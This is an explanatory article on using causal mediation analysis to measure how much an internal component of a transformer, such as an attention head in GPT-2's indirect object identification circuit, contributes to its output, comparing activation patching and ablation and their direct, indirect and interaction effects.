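# Measuring a Model Component's Causal Contribution When Later Computation Compensates

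## Mediation in causal inference and components in a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behavior through its internal parts. To measure how much one part matters, researchers usually replace its output with something else, run the network again and see how much the answer changes. The replacement also alters the input to later parts of the network, so the measured change combines the replaced part's contribution with how those later parts respond, and these two effects can oppose each other.

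Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) encountered this in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studied the language model GPT-2 small. They gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". Three of its internal parts, called attention heads, copy the name Mary from earlier in the sentence to the output. When they removed all three heads at once, the model's preference for Mary over John fell by only 5%.

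The model loses little without the three heads, but other heads took over their job once they were removed, so the 5% drop doesn't measure how much the three contributed in the intact model. Epidemiologists had met the same difficulty decades earlier when studying patients, and they developed a vocabulary for it.

### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the standard illustration of mediation. A drug treats a disease but causes headaches as a side effect. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. In causal inference, the drug is the treatment, recovery is the outcome, and aspirin is a mediator, which is a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome.

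Comparing treated with untreated patients, while letting everyone take as much aspirin as they like, gives the total effect of the drug. A doctor may need only this total, but it can hide opposing effects. Pearl also retells an older example about a birth-control pill that researchers suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill prevents pregnancy, which itself promotes thrombosis, so the total effect could be close to zero even if the pill also causes thrombosis directly. Removing the three heads similarly seems to cause a loss along one route and a gain along another.

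A researcher can isolate the drug's own action by fixing aspirin at the same dose for everybody and comparing treated with untreated patients. Pearl calls the result the controlled direct effect. Unless the variables combine linearly, this effect depends on the dose, so the drug can have one controlled direct effect without aspirin and another with two tablets a day. The researcher can instead hold each patient at the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug, which gives the natural direct effect. A manufacturer considering a version of the drug that doesn't cause headaches wants the natural direct effect, because people would still take different amounts of aspirin for their ordinary headaches.

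The natural direct effect can be zero when the controlled direct effect is not. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and who benefits from the drug only when taking aspirin. The natural direct effect is measured with aspirin held at the patient's untreated dose, which is zero, so the drug has no effect. The controlled direct effect can be measured with aspirin fixed at another dose, where the drug does help.

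Indirect effects through the aspirin are harder to define. Fixing the aspirin dose doesn't stop the drug from acting directly, so there is no controlled indirect effect. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug but give each patient the aspirin they would have taken on it. The resulting change in outcome is the pure indirect effect. The total indirect effect is the benefit lost when patients stay on the drug but their aspirin is reduced to the dose they would have taken without it. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and recovers only with both. The pure indirect effect is then zero, while the total indirect effect is the entire recovery. Both values are correct, and they differ because the aspirin helps only in combination with the drug.

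The term "natural indirect effect" is used for two different quantities. Pearl uses it for the pure indirect effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), which applies these ideas to language models, follows a convention from epidemiology and uses the term for the total indirect effect.

Pearl built on *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992), which separated direct from indirect effects and used the term "pure direct effect" for what Pearl later called the "natural direct effect". Robins and Richardson (2010) note the change of name in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*.

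In 1992, Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomized crossover trial, where each patient spends time both on and off the treatment, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Randomizing both treatment and mediator does not help either if the two interact. A natural effect depends on how a patient would recover under one condition with the aspirin dose they would take under the other. To measure it, a researcher would have to withhold the drug, record how much aspirin the patient takes, return the patient to their state before the experiment, and then give the drug with the recorded dose of aspirin. Robins and Richardson observe that such a return is usually impossible, most plainly when the outcome is death.

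### A transformer as a causal graph

A transformer, the architecture of GPT-2 and most later language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each position. At first this vector encodes only the token and its position. Each layer then adds to it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) add their outputs to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one, turns the matches into weights, and adds to the current position a weighted, transformed copy of what those positions hold. An MLP works on one position at a time and passes that position's vector through a bank of neurons. "Component" means anything that adds its output to the stream, down to a single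 neuron. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

Before each component reads the stream, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard size. After the last component, the vector is normalized once more, and a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The model assigns higher probability to tokens with higher logits. Without the final normalization, the logits would be the sum of the components' contributions.

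A component's output can thus reach the final matrix directly through the residual stream, or it can change what later heads and MLPs read and so change what they write. The prompt also influences the answer through parts of the model other than the component. These parts are the component's bypass, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that every component has one because of the residual stream. For an attention head, the bypass includes the other heads in its layer.

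Mediation analysis applies to a transformer in two ways that are easy to confuse. When an experimenter changes the prompt, the prompt corresponds to the drug and the component to the aspirin, and the direct effect is the part that bypasses the component. When an experimenter changes the component itself, the component corresponds to the drug and later components are the mediators. Wang and colleagues use "direct effect" in this second sense, to mean a head's influence on the logits that no other head relays.

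An epidemiologist has to argue for a causal graph and worry about unmeasured common causes. For a network, *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2026) treats the computation graph as, by definition, the full causal graph from input to output, so neither problem arises. An experimenter can read any variable in the graph and set it to any value, including values it would never take by itself. A clinical trial cannot return a patient to their starting state, but researchers can return a network to its starting state by running it again, because the same prompt produces the same internal values each time. They can save a head's output on one prompt and insert it during a run on another. This makes Robins and Greenland's impossible experiment routine, and it yields natural effects for individual prompts as well as averages. The open questions are which effect to compute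 and what a given effect allows researchers to conclude about the component.

### Replacing a component's output

Most experiments start from a clean prompt, which produces the behavior under study. Many also use a counterfactual prompt, a matched text that changes or removes the behavior. The common interventions differ in which prompt the model runs on and what value replaces the component's output.

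| Intervention | Prompt the model runs on | Replacement for the component's output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Clean | Zeros |
| Mean ablation | Clean | The component's average over a reference set of prompts |
| Resample ablation | Clean | The component's value on an unrelated prompt |
| Noising | Clean | The component's value on the counterfactual prompt |
| Denoising | Counterfactual | The component's value on the clean prompt |

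Activation patching covers both noising and denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome", and the counterfactual "The Louvre is in". To denoise an MLP, a researcher saves its output on the Colosseum prompt, inserts that output into a run on the Louvre prompt, and checks whether "Rome" becomes more likely relative to "Paris". This tests whether the Colosseum output is enough to restore the behavior. Noising inserts the MLP's Louvre output into the Colosseum run to test whether the behavior needs the original output. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the answer to one question does not settle the other.

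The counterfactual prompt determines which components patching can find. If the researcher replaces the Louvre sentence with an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, patching finds the components that respond to the text's language and misses those that process landmarks. In the 2024 version of their survey, Mueller and colleagues describe matched prompts as precise but liable to miss components, because patching cannot detect a component that takes the same value on both prompts.

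Ablation has the opposite character. It removes whatever the component carries, relevant or not, and so it also flags components of little general interest. The survey's example is a neuron that responds to the word "dog": ablating it may hurt the model's choice between "is" and "are" after that noun, yet it reveals nothing general about grammar. The replacement value brings its own troubles. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may depend on an earlier one's average output as if it were a constant; Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice. Mean ablation keeps that constant and deletes only what varies across the reference set, though the average can be a vector that no actual prompt produces. Resample ablation at least inserts a value that the component really takes somewhere. (Heimersheim and Nanda use "resample ablation" for noising as well,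 so the term needs checking from paper to paper.)

Zero and mean ablation are like giving the patient an aspirin dose chosen by the experimenter, whereas patching is like giving the patient the dose they would take in the other condition. Working out exactly which effect each procedure estimates takes some algebra.

Most of these experiments use the logit difference as the outcome, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of one specific wrong answer, such as "Rome" minus "Paris". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, so a component that only makes the model expect a city isn't counted as helping it pick the right one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend this measure partly because it can also detect components that work against the right answer. By convention, an effect is positive when the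 component supports the behavior. For ablation or noising, the effect is therefore the logit difference without the intervention minus the logit difference with it. For denoising, the order of subtraction is reversed.

### The indirect object identification task

The sentence about Mary and John comes from a task called indirect object identification (IOI), the most studied test case for these methods. Each sentence introduces two names, repeats one as the subject of the second clause, and stops just before the other name, which is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On these sentences, intact GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name.

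Researchers pair these sentences with more than one kind of counterfactual. Some swap the roles of the names, so that Mary gives the drink and "John" becomes the right answer. The swapped sentence still contains a repeated name, so the output of a component that only detects repetition should not change. Wang and colleagues instead used sentences with three unrelated names, in which no name repeats and there is no right answer. They also computed their mean-ablation averages over such sentences, because averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats.

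A simple procedure for the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues traced a similar procedure to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups. In the example sentence, the groups work as follows.

- **Previous-token heads** act at the word after the first "John" and record there that the preceding word was "John".
- **Duplicate-token heads** act at the second "John", attend to the first one and write down its position.
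- **Induction heads** also act at the second "John". They use the previous-token heads' record to find the word after the first "John", and they too signal where the first one stood and that the name has come up before.
- **S-inhibition heads** (S for subject) act at the end of the sentence. They pick up the signal from the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from that name.
- **Name movers** attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. These are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the three that Wang and colleagues removed.
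- **Negative name movers**, heads 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but push down the logit of the name they attend to.
- **Backup name movers** do not normally carry the name to the output, and take on that role when the name movers are missing. Wang and colleagues put eight heads in this group.

All seven groups consist of attention heads. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLPs or the normalization steps in these experiments, so when they removed a head, those parts also recomputed and may have caused some of the reaction to the removal.

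## What patching and ablation estimate, derived from four model runs

Take a clean prompt a, a counterfactual prompt a' and one component of the model. M(a) stands for the component's output on the clean prompt, M(a') for its output on the counterfactual prompt, and Y for the logit difference at the end of a run. Noising and denoising compare four runs:

- Y(a): the model runs on the clean prompt, with no intervention.
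- Y(a'): the model runs on the counterfactual prompt, with no intervention.
- Y(a, M(a')): the model runs on the clean prompt with the component's counterfactual output inserted. This is noising.
- Y(a', M(a)): the model runs on the counterfactual prompt with the component's clean output inserted. This is denoising.

Inserting M(a) into the clean run would change nothing, so Y(a) equals Y(a, M(a)). For the same reason, Y(a') equals Y(a', M(a')). The four runs therefore cover every pairing of a component output (a or a') with a state of its bypass (M(a) or M(a')).

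| | Component output M(a') | Component output M(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass sees a' | Y(a') | Y(a', M(a)) |
| Bypass sees a | Y(a, M(a')) | Y(a) |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that these two ingredients are enough because later layers receive only the sum of the component's output and its bypass. Those layers recompute in all four runs, so the measurements already include any response they have to a patch.

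### Direct effects, indirect effects and their interaction

Along a row of the table, only the component's output changes. The bottom row gives the total indirect effect, which noising measures, and the top row gives the pure indirect effect, which denoising measures:

TIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))

PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')

Down a column, only the bypass changes. The left column gives the pure direct effect, which is the effect of the prompt change while the component keeps its counterfactual output:

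PDE = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')

The total effect of the prompt change is TE = Y(a) − Y(a'), which leads from the top left corner of the table to the bottom right. Going down the left column and then along the bottom row gives TE = PDE + TIE. The mediated interaction is the difference between the two rows:

INT = TIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')

Substituting PIE + INT for TIE gives the three-way decomposition, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove for any single head or MLP in a transformer:

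TE = PIE + PDE + INT

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, 0 on the counterfactual prompt, 3 after noising and 2 after denoising. Then TIE is 1, PIE is 2, PDE is 3 and INT is −1, and the total effect is PIE + PDE + INT = 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. The component's effect is twice as large when the rest of the model runs on the counterfactual prompt as when it runs on the clean one.

Going along the top row of the table and then down the right column instead gives TE = PIE + (PDE + INT), where epidemiologists call the sum in parentheses the total direct effect. Both decompositions are exact. They differ in whether they count the interaction as part of the indirect effect or the direct effect, and the four runs provide no basis for choosing between them.

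Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the top row of the table, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the name for the bottom row because noising is the more common experiment on transformers. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) also uses it for the bottom row. Both definitions keep the prompt fixed and change only the mediator. Swapping the labels a and a' while keeping the same Y turns the PIE into the TIE with its sign reversed. So a reported natural indirect effect is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which prompt the model was running on.

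### Two small examples

The gap between noising and denoising is easiest to see in toy models where the component and its bypass each carry a 1 on the clean prompt and a 0 on the counterfactual prompt. An OR gate outputs 1 if either value is 1, and an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are. The last row of the table adds the two values for comparison.

| Output rule | Y(a) | Y(a') | Y(a, M(a')) | Y(a', M(a)) | PIE | TIE | INT | PDE | TE |
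|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Noising misses the component in the OR gate. It removes the component's 1, but the bypass still supplies another, so the output doesn't change. Denoising misses the component in the AND gate, because restoring its 1 doesn't change the output while the bypass carries a 0. Ranking components by only one of these experiments will therefore overlook one kind of component. Heimersheim and Nanda used the same two gates to explain why noising and denoising give different results.

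For the patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, the two treatments act as an AND gate, because recovery requires both. Interaction can also reverse an effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a study in which alcohol promoted infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and prevented it in older ones. A component could similarly have a positive PIE and a negative TIE, supporting the right answer on the counterfactual prompt and working against it on the clean one.

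Either redundancy or backup can produce a negative INT. The OR gate is redundant: its bypass supplies a 1 all along, so no part of the model reacts to the loss of the component. A model would give the same four numbers if it had a backup head that was inactive while the component worked and wrote a 1 when the component's output disappeared, if the prompt was clean. Distinguishing redundancy from backup requires other experiments that examine what later components do.

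Averages can also hide interaction. If a component behaves like the OR gate on half of the prompts and like the AND gate on the other half, its average PIE and average TIE are both 0.5 and its average INT is 0. A component with no interaction could have the same averages, yet here noising and denoising give opposite results on every prompt.

### The prompt as treatment and the component as treatment

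So far the treatment has been the change of prompt. In much of the literature on self-repair, the treatment is instead the component, so "direct", "indirect" and "total" refer to different things.

| | Prompt as treatment | Component as treatment |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The prompt, from a' to a | The component's output, from M(a') to M(a), always on prompt a |
| Mediator | The component | Later heads and MLPs |
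| Direct effect | What reaches the answer around the component | What the component adds to the logits without help from later heads and MLPs |
| Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | Total indirect effect | Total effect |

As the last row shows, noising a component yields one number that is both an indirect effect of the prompt and a total effect of the component, so papers can correctly call it either. The word "direct" also changes meaning between the two framings. Whatever a component writes straight to the logits is a direct effect of the component but part of the prompt's *indirect* effect.

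Compensation is defined in the framing where the component is the treatment. Suppose noising a head lowers the logit difference by 0.5, but noising it while freezing every later component at its clean-run value lowers the logit difference by 2. The head's total effect is then 0.5 and its direct effect is 2, so its indirect effect, through the later components, is −1.5. Compensation is the direct effect minus the total effect, here 1.5, which is the indirect effect with the sign reversed.

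A negative INT does not measure compensation, and either can occur without the other. INT compares the component's total effects on two prompts, whereas measuring compensation requires comparing its direct and total effects on one prompt.

Compensation can occur without interaction. Suppose a component writes 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, and a later head always subtracts half of what the component wrote. Noising the component lowers the output by 1 and denoising it raises the output by 1, so INT is 0. With the later head frozen, noising lowers the output by 2, so the compensation is 1. Interaction can also occur without compensation, as when the OR gate is the model's last step. With no later component to freeze, the direct effect equals the total effect. Both are 0, so the compensation is 0, but INT is −1.

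### What ablation to a constant estimates

Zero ablation and mean ablation insert a constant c that doesn't depend on the prompt the model is running on. This adds two possible runs, Y(a, c) and Y(a', c). Their difference is the controlled direct effect, the effect of the prompt change when the component is stuck at c:

CDE(c) = Y(a, c) − Y(a', c)

The difference TE − CDE(c) is the part of the total effect that fixing the component eliminates, and it depends on the constant c. In the OR gate, holding the component at 0 lets the bypass switch the output between 0 and 1, so CDE(0) is 1 and the ablation eliminates nothing. Holding the component at 1 keeps the output at 1 on both prompts, so CDE(1) is 0 and the ablation eliminates the entire effect. In the AND gate, these two results are swapped.

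Most ablation experiments on language models don't compute either quantity. They run the model on the clean prompt only and report the drop Y(a) − Y(a, c). Rearranging the terms shows how this relates to the part eliminated:

TE − CDE(c) = [Y(a) − Y(a, c)] − [Y(a') − Y(a', c)]

The usual experiment measures the first bracket and omits the second, which is the drop that the same ablation causes on the counterfactual prompt. Its result equals the full expression only if ablation leaves the counterfactual prompt's logit difference unchanged. The single-prompt drop is also not a controlled direct effect, which compares two ablated runs. The drop equals the TIE if c = M(a'), but an average over many prompts rarely equals the component's output on one of them.

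The omitted bracket can matter a great deal. Suppose a component writes the same vector on both prompts, and later layers depend on that vector. Zero ablation lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1 on the clean prompt and from 1 to −2 on the counterfactual prompt. The drop on the clean prompt is 3, as large as the total effect of the prompt change, but the ablation removes none of that effect because the drop on the counterfactual prompt is also 3. Both patching effects are zero because M(a) equals M(a').

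In the other framing, a single-prompt drop is the total effect, on this prompt, of having the component's actual output in place rather than c. That effect includes any harm caused by c being an unusual value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that mean ablation defines no PIE or INT, because no input produces the mean.

### The four-way decomposition

Is the part that ablation eliminates a causal quantity at all? *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, an overview for medical researchers, denies that subtracting the controlled direct effect leaves anything with a meaningful causal interpretation once treatment and mediator interact. That goes too far. In 2014 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele split the total effect into four parts, and the split shows exactly what the remainder contains. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the parts for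 any fixed level of the mediator. In the notation used here:

TE = CDE(c) + INTref(c) + INT + PIE

The new term, INTref(c), is the reference interaction:

INTref(c) = [Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')] − [Y(a, c) − Y(a', c)]

The first bracket is the PDE and the second is CDE(c). The reference interaction is therefore the change in the prompt's direct effect when the component's output changes from the constant c to its ordinary counterfactual value. It is zero if c equals that value.

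VanderWeele's four parts separate mediation from interaction. CDE(c) involves neither. INTref(c) is interaction without mediation, because it requires the component to be at a certain level but doesn't require the prompt change to set that level. INT involves both, and PIE is mediation alone. Ablation eliminates the sum of the last three parts, which is a well-defined causal quantity but mixes the effect the component transmits with the effect it only makes possible by being present.

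The gates show how the parts shift with the constant. TE is 1 in every row.

| Gate | c | CDE(c) | INTref(c) | INT | PIE | Eliminated, TE − CDE(c) | Drop on clean prompt alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

INT and PIE don't depend on the constant the experimenter picks, because they use only values that the component takes on the two prompts. CDE and INTref do depend on it, and changing the constant raises one as it lowers the other. In the second row, an ablation experiment that uses only the clean prompt shows no effect, even though fixing the component at 1 stops the model's output from depending on the prompt.

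A researcher needs six runs to get all four parts, which takes little compute for one component. Reporting the four parts would settle most arguments about what a given ablation score means.

### Why epidemiologists need an assumption that networks do not

Two of the four runs that define PIE and TIE have no counterpart in a clinical trial, because nobody can return a patient to their starting state. Epidemiologists instead estimate the average of Y(a, M(a')) from different groups of people. They take treated people at each mediator level m, average their outcomes, and weight each average by how common that level is among the untreated:

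average of Y(a, M(a')) = sum over m of [average Y among the treated with mediator m] × [share of the untreated with mediator m]

Even in a randomized trial with no ordinary confounding, this formula also requires that the outcome a person would have on the treatment at mediator level m be statistically independent of the mediator level the same person would have without the treatment. This is called the cross-world independence assumption because it links what would happen to one person under two incompatible treatments. No experiment can enforce it, and *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) reports that this has roughly divided the field into skeptics and advocates of the causal models that include the assumption.

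Andrews and Didelez construct a case where the assumption fails even though every condition that a trial could check holds. Knee replacement may improve older people's quality of life partly by letting them walk faster. In the example, a gene damages knee joints and also makes surgical wounds scar badly. Without surgery, the gene makes people walk slowly but doesn't otherwise affect their quality of life. With surgery, the artificial joint removes the gene's effect on walking, but the scars lower quality of life at any given walking speed. The gene therefore causes no confounding within either world, but it creates an association between walking speed without surgery and quality of life at a given walking speed with surgery, which the formula treats as independent.

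They then simulated 327,680 versions of this example for each of two kinds of outcome, a continuous score and a yes-or-no measure of good quality of life. In one version with the yes-or-no outcome, the true natural direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017. Without the cross-world assumption, the data in that version were compatible with any value from −0.424 to 0.566. The errors in the plausible settings were small in absolute terms, at most 0.04 for this outcome, but the bounds show how much of the apparent precision comes from the assumption.

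In a network, noising yields Y(a, M(a')) directly for each pair of prompts, so neither the formula nor its assumption is needed. Activation patching is also a well-defined intervention that produces Y(a, M(a')), which answers the objection by critics of natural effects in epidemiology that no such intervention exists.

Some epidemiologists avoid the assumption by estimating a different kind of effect. Andrews and Didelez describe "interventional" effects, which give each person a mediator value drawn at random from a treatment group instead of the value that person would have had. Resample ablation similarly replaces a component's output with its output on an unrelated prompt. Experimenters working with a network don't need random replacements to get an answer, so they can choose between matched and random ones based on what they want to know. With the interventional versions, the direct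 and indirect effects may no longer add up to the total.

### The recanting witness

A common reason cross-world independence fails is that a variable upstream of the mediator also affects the outcome by another route. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out when such a variable makes a path-specific effect impossible to recover, even with unlimited experiments. A path-specific effect is the effect of a change that travels only along chosen arrows of a causal graph, while every other arrow carries the value it would have had without the change.

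Avin and colleagues use the AIDS drug AZT as an example. In their graph, the drug can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and by leading doctors to prescribe antibiotics. Suppose a researcher wants to measure the effect of AZT on survival while holding the influence of antibiotics at what it would be without the drug. Pneumonia must then affect survival directly as if the patient had taken AZT, but affect the antibiotics as if the patient had not. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who changes their testimony. Headaches, another side effect, don't cause this problem because they affect survival only through painkillers, so holding the painkillers' influence fixed never requires headaches to take two values at once.

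The proof compares two imaginary populations, each with three equally common types of patient. In the first population, treatment causes a symptom in the first type and removes it in the other two. In the second, the first type always has the symptom, the second type loses it under treatment, and the third never has it. In both populations, two thirds of untreated patients and one third of treated patients have the symptom, so no trial can tell the populations apart. But treatment changes the symptom in everybody in the first population and in only a third of people in the second. An effect that depends on both the treated and untreated outcomes in the same patient can therefore differ between the two populations.

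In a transformer, the residual stream just before a component is always a recanting witness, because it feeds both the component and the later layers directly. Denoising requires the component to receive the stream from the clean prompt while everything else receives the stream from the counterfactual prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that every component has such a witness by construction, and take this as a reason to doubt that noising isolates a component's own contribution.

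The theorem of Avin and colleagues, however, is about what researchers can infer from experiments on a population. An experimenter who can save and insert activations can compute a patching effect directly, even when there is a recanting witness. The recanting witness does guarantee that the component's output and the bypass, which both depend on the prompt, meet again in the stream and go through the same later computation, where they can interact.

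Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the PIE is the path-specific effect that results from blocking every bypass arrow, and they describe the TIE as the PIE plus an interaction. This description depends on their using the counterfactual prompt as the reference for the path-specific effect. If the clean prompt is the reference instead, the effect of changing a to a' through the component alone is the TIE with its sign reversed. Each effect is therefore free of interaction relative to its own reference prompt, so the PIE is not a truer measure of the component's contribution. A researcher should prefer the TIE if they care about the component in the model's normal run, and the PIE if they care about it in a run where the rest of the model lacks the clean prompt's information.

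### How large the interaction can be

Later layers receive only the sum of the component's output and its bypass, so Y depends on a single vector, the residual stream at the point where the component writes. Let u be the change in the component's output from the counterfactual prompt to the clean one, and v the change in the bypass. If z is the stream on the counterfactual prompt, the four runs evaluate Y at z, z + u, z + v and z + u + v, the corners of a parallelogram.

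PIE is the change in Y along the edge from z to z + u. TIE is the change along the opposite edge, from z + v to z + u + v. They can differ only if the slope of Y in the direction u changes as the stream moves by v. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how slopes change. Applying the fundamental theorem of calculus once in each direction, Vaidyanathan and colleagues obtain an exact formula, in which H is the Hessian averaged over the parallelogram:

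INT = uᵀHv

If K is the largest curvature anywhere in the parallelogram (the maximum of the Hessian's spectral norm), it follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖u‖ × ‖v‖ × K

So the interaction is small if the component's output barely changes between prompts, if the bypass barely changes, or if the later computation is nearly linear over that range. The formula also holds for the gates. With m for the component and b for the bypass, the AND gate is mb and the OR gate is m + b − mb. Their mixed second derivatives are +1 and −1, and since both changes have size 1, INT is +1 for AND and −1 for OR.

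In a real transformer, the curvature comes from attention, the MLPs' activation functions and normalization. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so a component that changes the query interacts with a bypass that changes the key, much as in an AND gate. Even the last MLP can interact with its bypass. Only the final normalization and a linear map to the logits follow it, but the normalization divides by the size of the whole residual stream, which the bypass affects.

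INT is exactly zero if any of three conditions holds. First, the component has the same output on both prompts, in which case PIE and TIE are also zero. Second, the bypass is the same on both prompts, which will hardly ever happen because the residual stream carries the embedding of every word that changed. Third, the effects of moving the component and moving the bypass add up over the whole parallelogram, as they do whenever the later computation is affine there (linear plus a constant).

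It also holds in many of the small transformers built by Tracr, a compiler that turns human-written programs into models researchers use to test interpretability methods. Tracr stores each program variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Interaction therefore arises only where an operation combines the patched variable with another variable that also differs between the prompts. Good performance on these models is thus little evidence that a method can handle interaction.

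The bound is only an upper limit, so the interaction can be small even when the prompts differ a lot. Choosing prompts that differ very little is an easy way to make noising and denoising agree, but it also shrinks the component's own change, which makes the component harder to find. For a head that only detects repetition, swapping the roles of Mary and John gives an interaction close to zero because the head's whole measured effect is close to zero.

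## Experiments that swap activations between two prompts

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) was an early use of mediation analysis on language models and studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" is about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio is about 13.1. Vig and colleagues used this ratio as their outcome and defined the total effect as its proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. They combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions and patched single neurons, meaning single coordinates of a layer's vector at the profession word.

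For attention heads, they used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the probabilities of the continuations "was screaming" and "was caring". The counterfactual sentence replaced "she" with "he". They swapped in only a head's attention weights from the counterfactual sentence, so the head's output still combined information from the original sentence, but with the counterfactual weights.

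Their natural indirect effect comes from running the original sentence with the component set to its value from the changed sentence. If the changed sentence is a and the original is a', this is denoising. The natural indirect effect is then the PIE divided by the original ratio, and the natural direct effect is the PDE divided by the same ratio.

In GPT-2 small, patching just 10 heads matched the effect of patching all 144, and the first six heads that a greedy search picked were in layers 4 and 5. The direct and indirect effects also nearly added up to the total effect, which Vig and colleagues called surprising for such a nonlinear model. The sum is exact only if INT is zero, so they compared each head's effect in the two sentences, across all heads and examples in one dataset. A fitted line had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78, so the two effects agreed on average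 but differed somewhat in individual cases.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this agreement to the prompts. Changing one pronoun only slightly alters the component and its bypass, which keeps the bound on INT small. The small size of the effects probably helped too. The outcome is a ratio of probabilities, which is the exponential of a logit difference, so effects that add in logits multiply in the ratio. Multiplying is close to adding when the changes are small, and the total effect on these sentences was only 0.25 in GPT-2 small.

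On the profession sentences, the total effect averaged 112.3, while the neurons' separate effects summed to only 4.0. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons work synergistically, but part of this gap must come from measuring effects on a ratio. If two neurons each triple the ratio, each has an effect of 2, but together they multiply it by nine, an effect of 8, even though their effects on the logit difference would add exactly.

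### How far noising and denoising agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the disagreement between noising and denoising more widely, in GPT-2 small, medium and XL and in models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They ran every patch exactly, without the gradient approximations that researchers often use to save compute. For each task, they averaged each attention head's TIE and PIE separately over the prompts and ranked the heads by each average. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

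One of the tasks, greater-than, uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 43. The correlations for GPT-2 small were as follows.

| Task | Change from the clean to the counterfactual prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, swapped names | The two names trade roles | 0.919 |
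| Gender bias | A word that indicates gender changes | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | The last two digits of the first year become 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI, unrelated names | Three random names replace the originals | 0.509 |

Larger models showed lower agreement on the last two tasks. GPT-2 medium had a correlation of only 0.15 on IOI with unrelated names, and GPT-2 XL had 0.10 on greater-than. The important heads do change rank in the IOI task, but a low correlation alone doesn't show this, because a rank correlation counts every head equally, including the many whose effects are close to zero.

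Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the pattern by how similar the two prompts are. That can't be simply a matter of how many words change, because the greater-than prompts differ only in two digits. Symmetry offers another explanation. Nanda (2023), in *How to Think About Activation Patching*, observed that when an IOI sentence is paired with its swapped version, either one could serve as the clean prompt. Suppose Y is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and "Mary" is right on prompt a. Denoising a head then gives

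PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')

Now take the same pair in the opposite order, with a' as the clean prompt. "John" is the right answer, so the outcome is −Y, and noising gives

TIE = −Y(a') − [−Y(a', M(a))] = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')

The two expressions are identical, so if a dataset contains each pair in both orders, each head's average TIE equals its average PIE, however large the interaction is on individual pairs. The swapped-name sentences nearly meet this condition, and so does subject-verb agreement if singular and plural sentences are about equally common. The high correlations for these tasks are therefore weak evidence that interaction is small on any given prompt. Averaging the absolute value of INT over pairs would be a better test.

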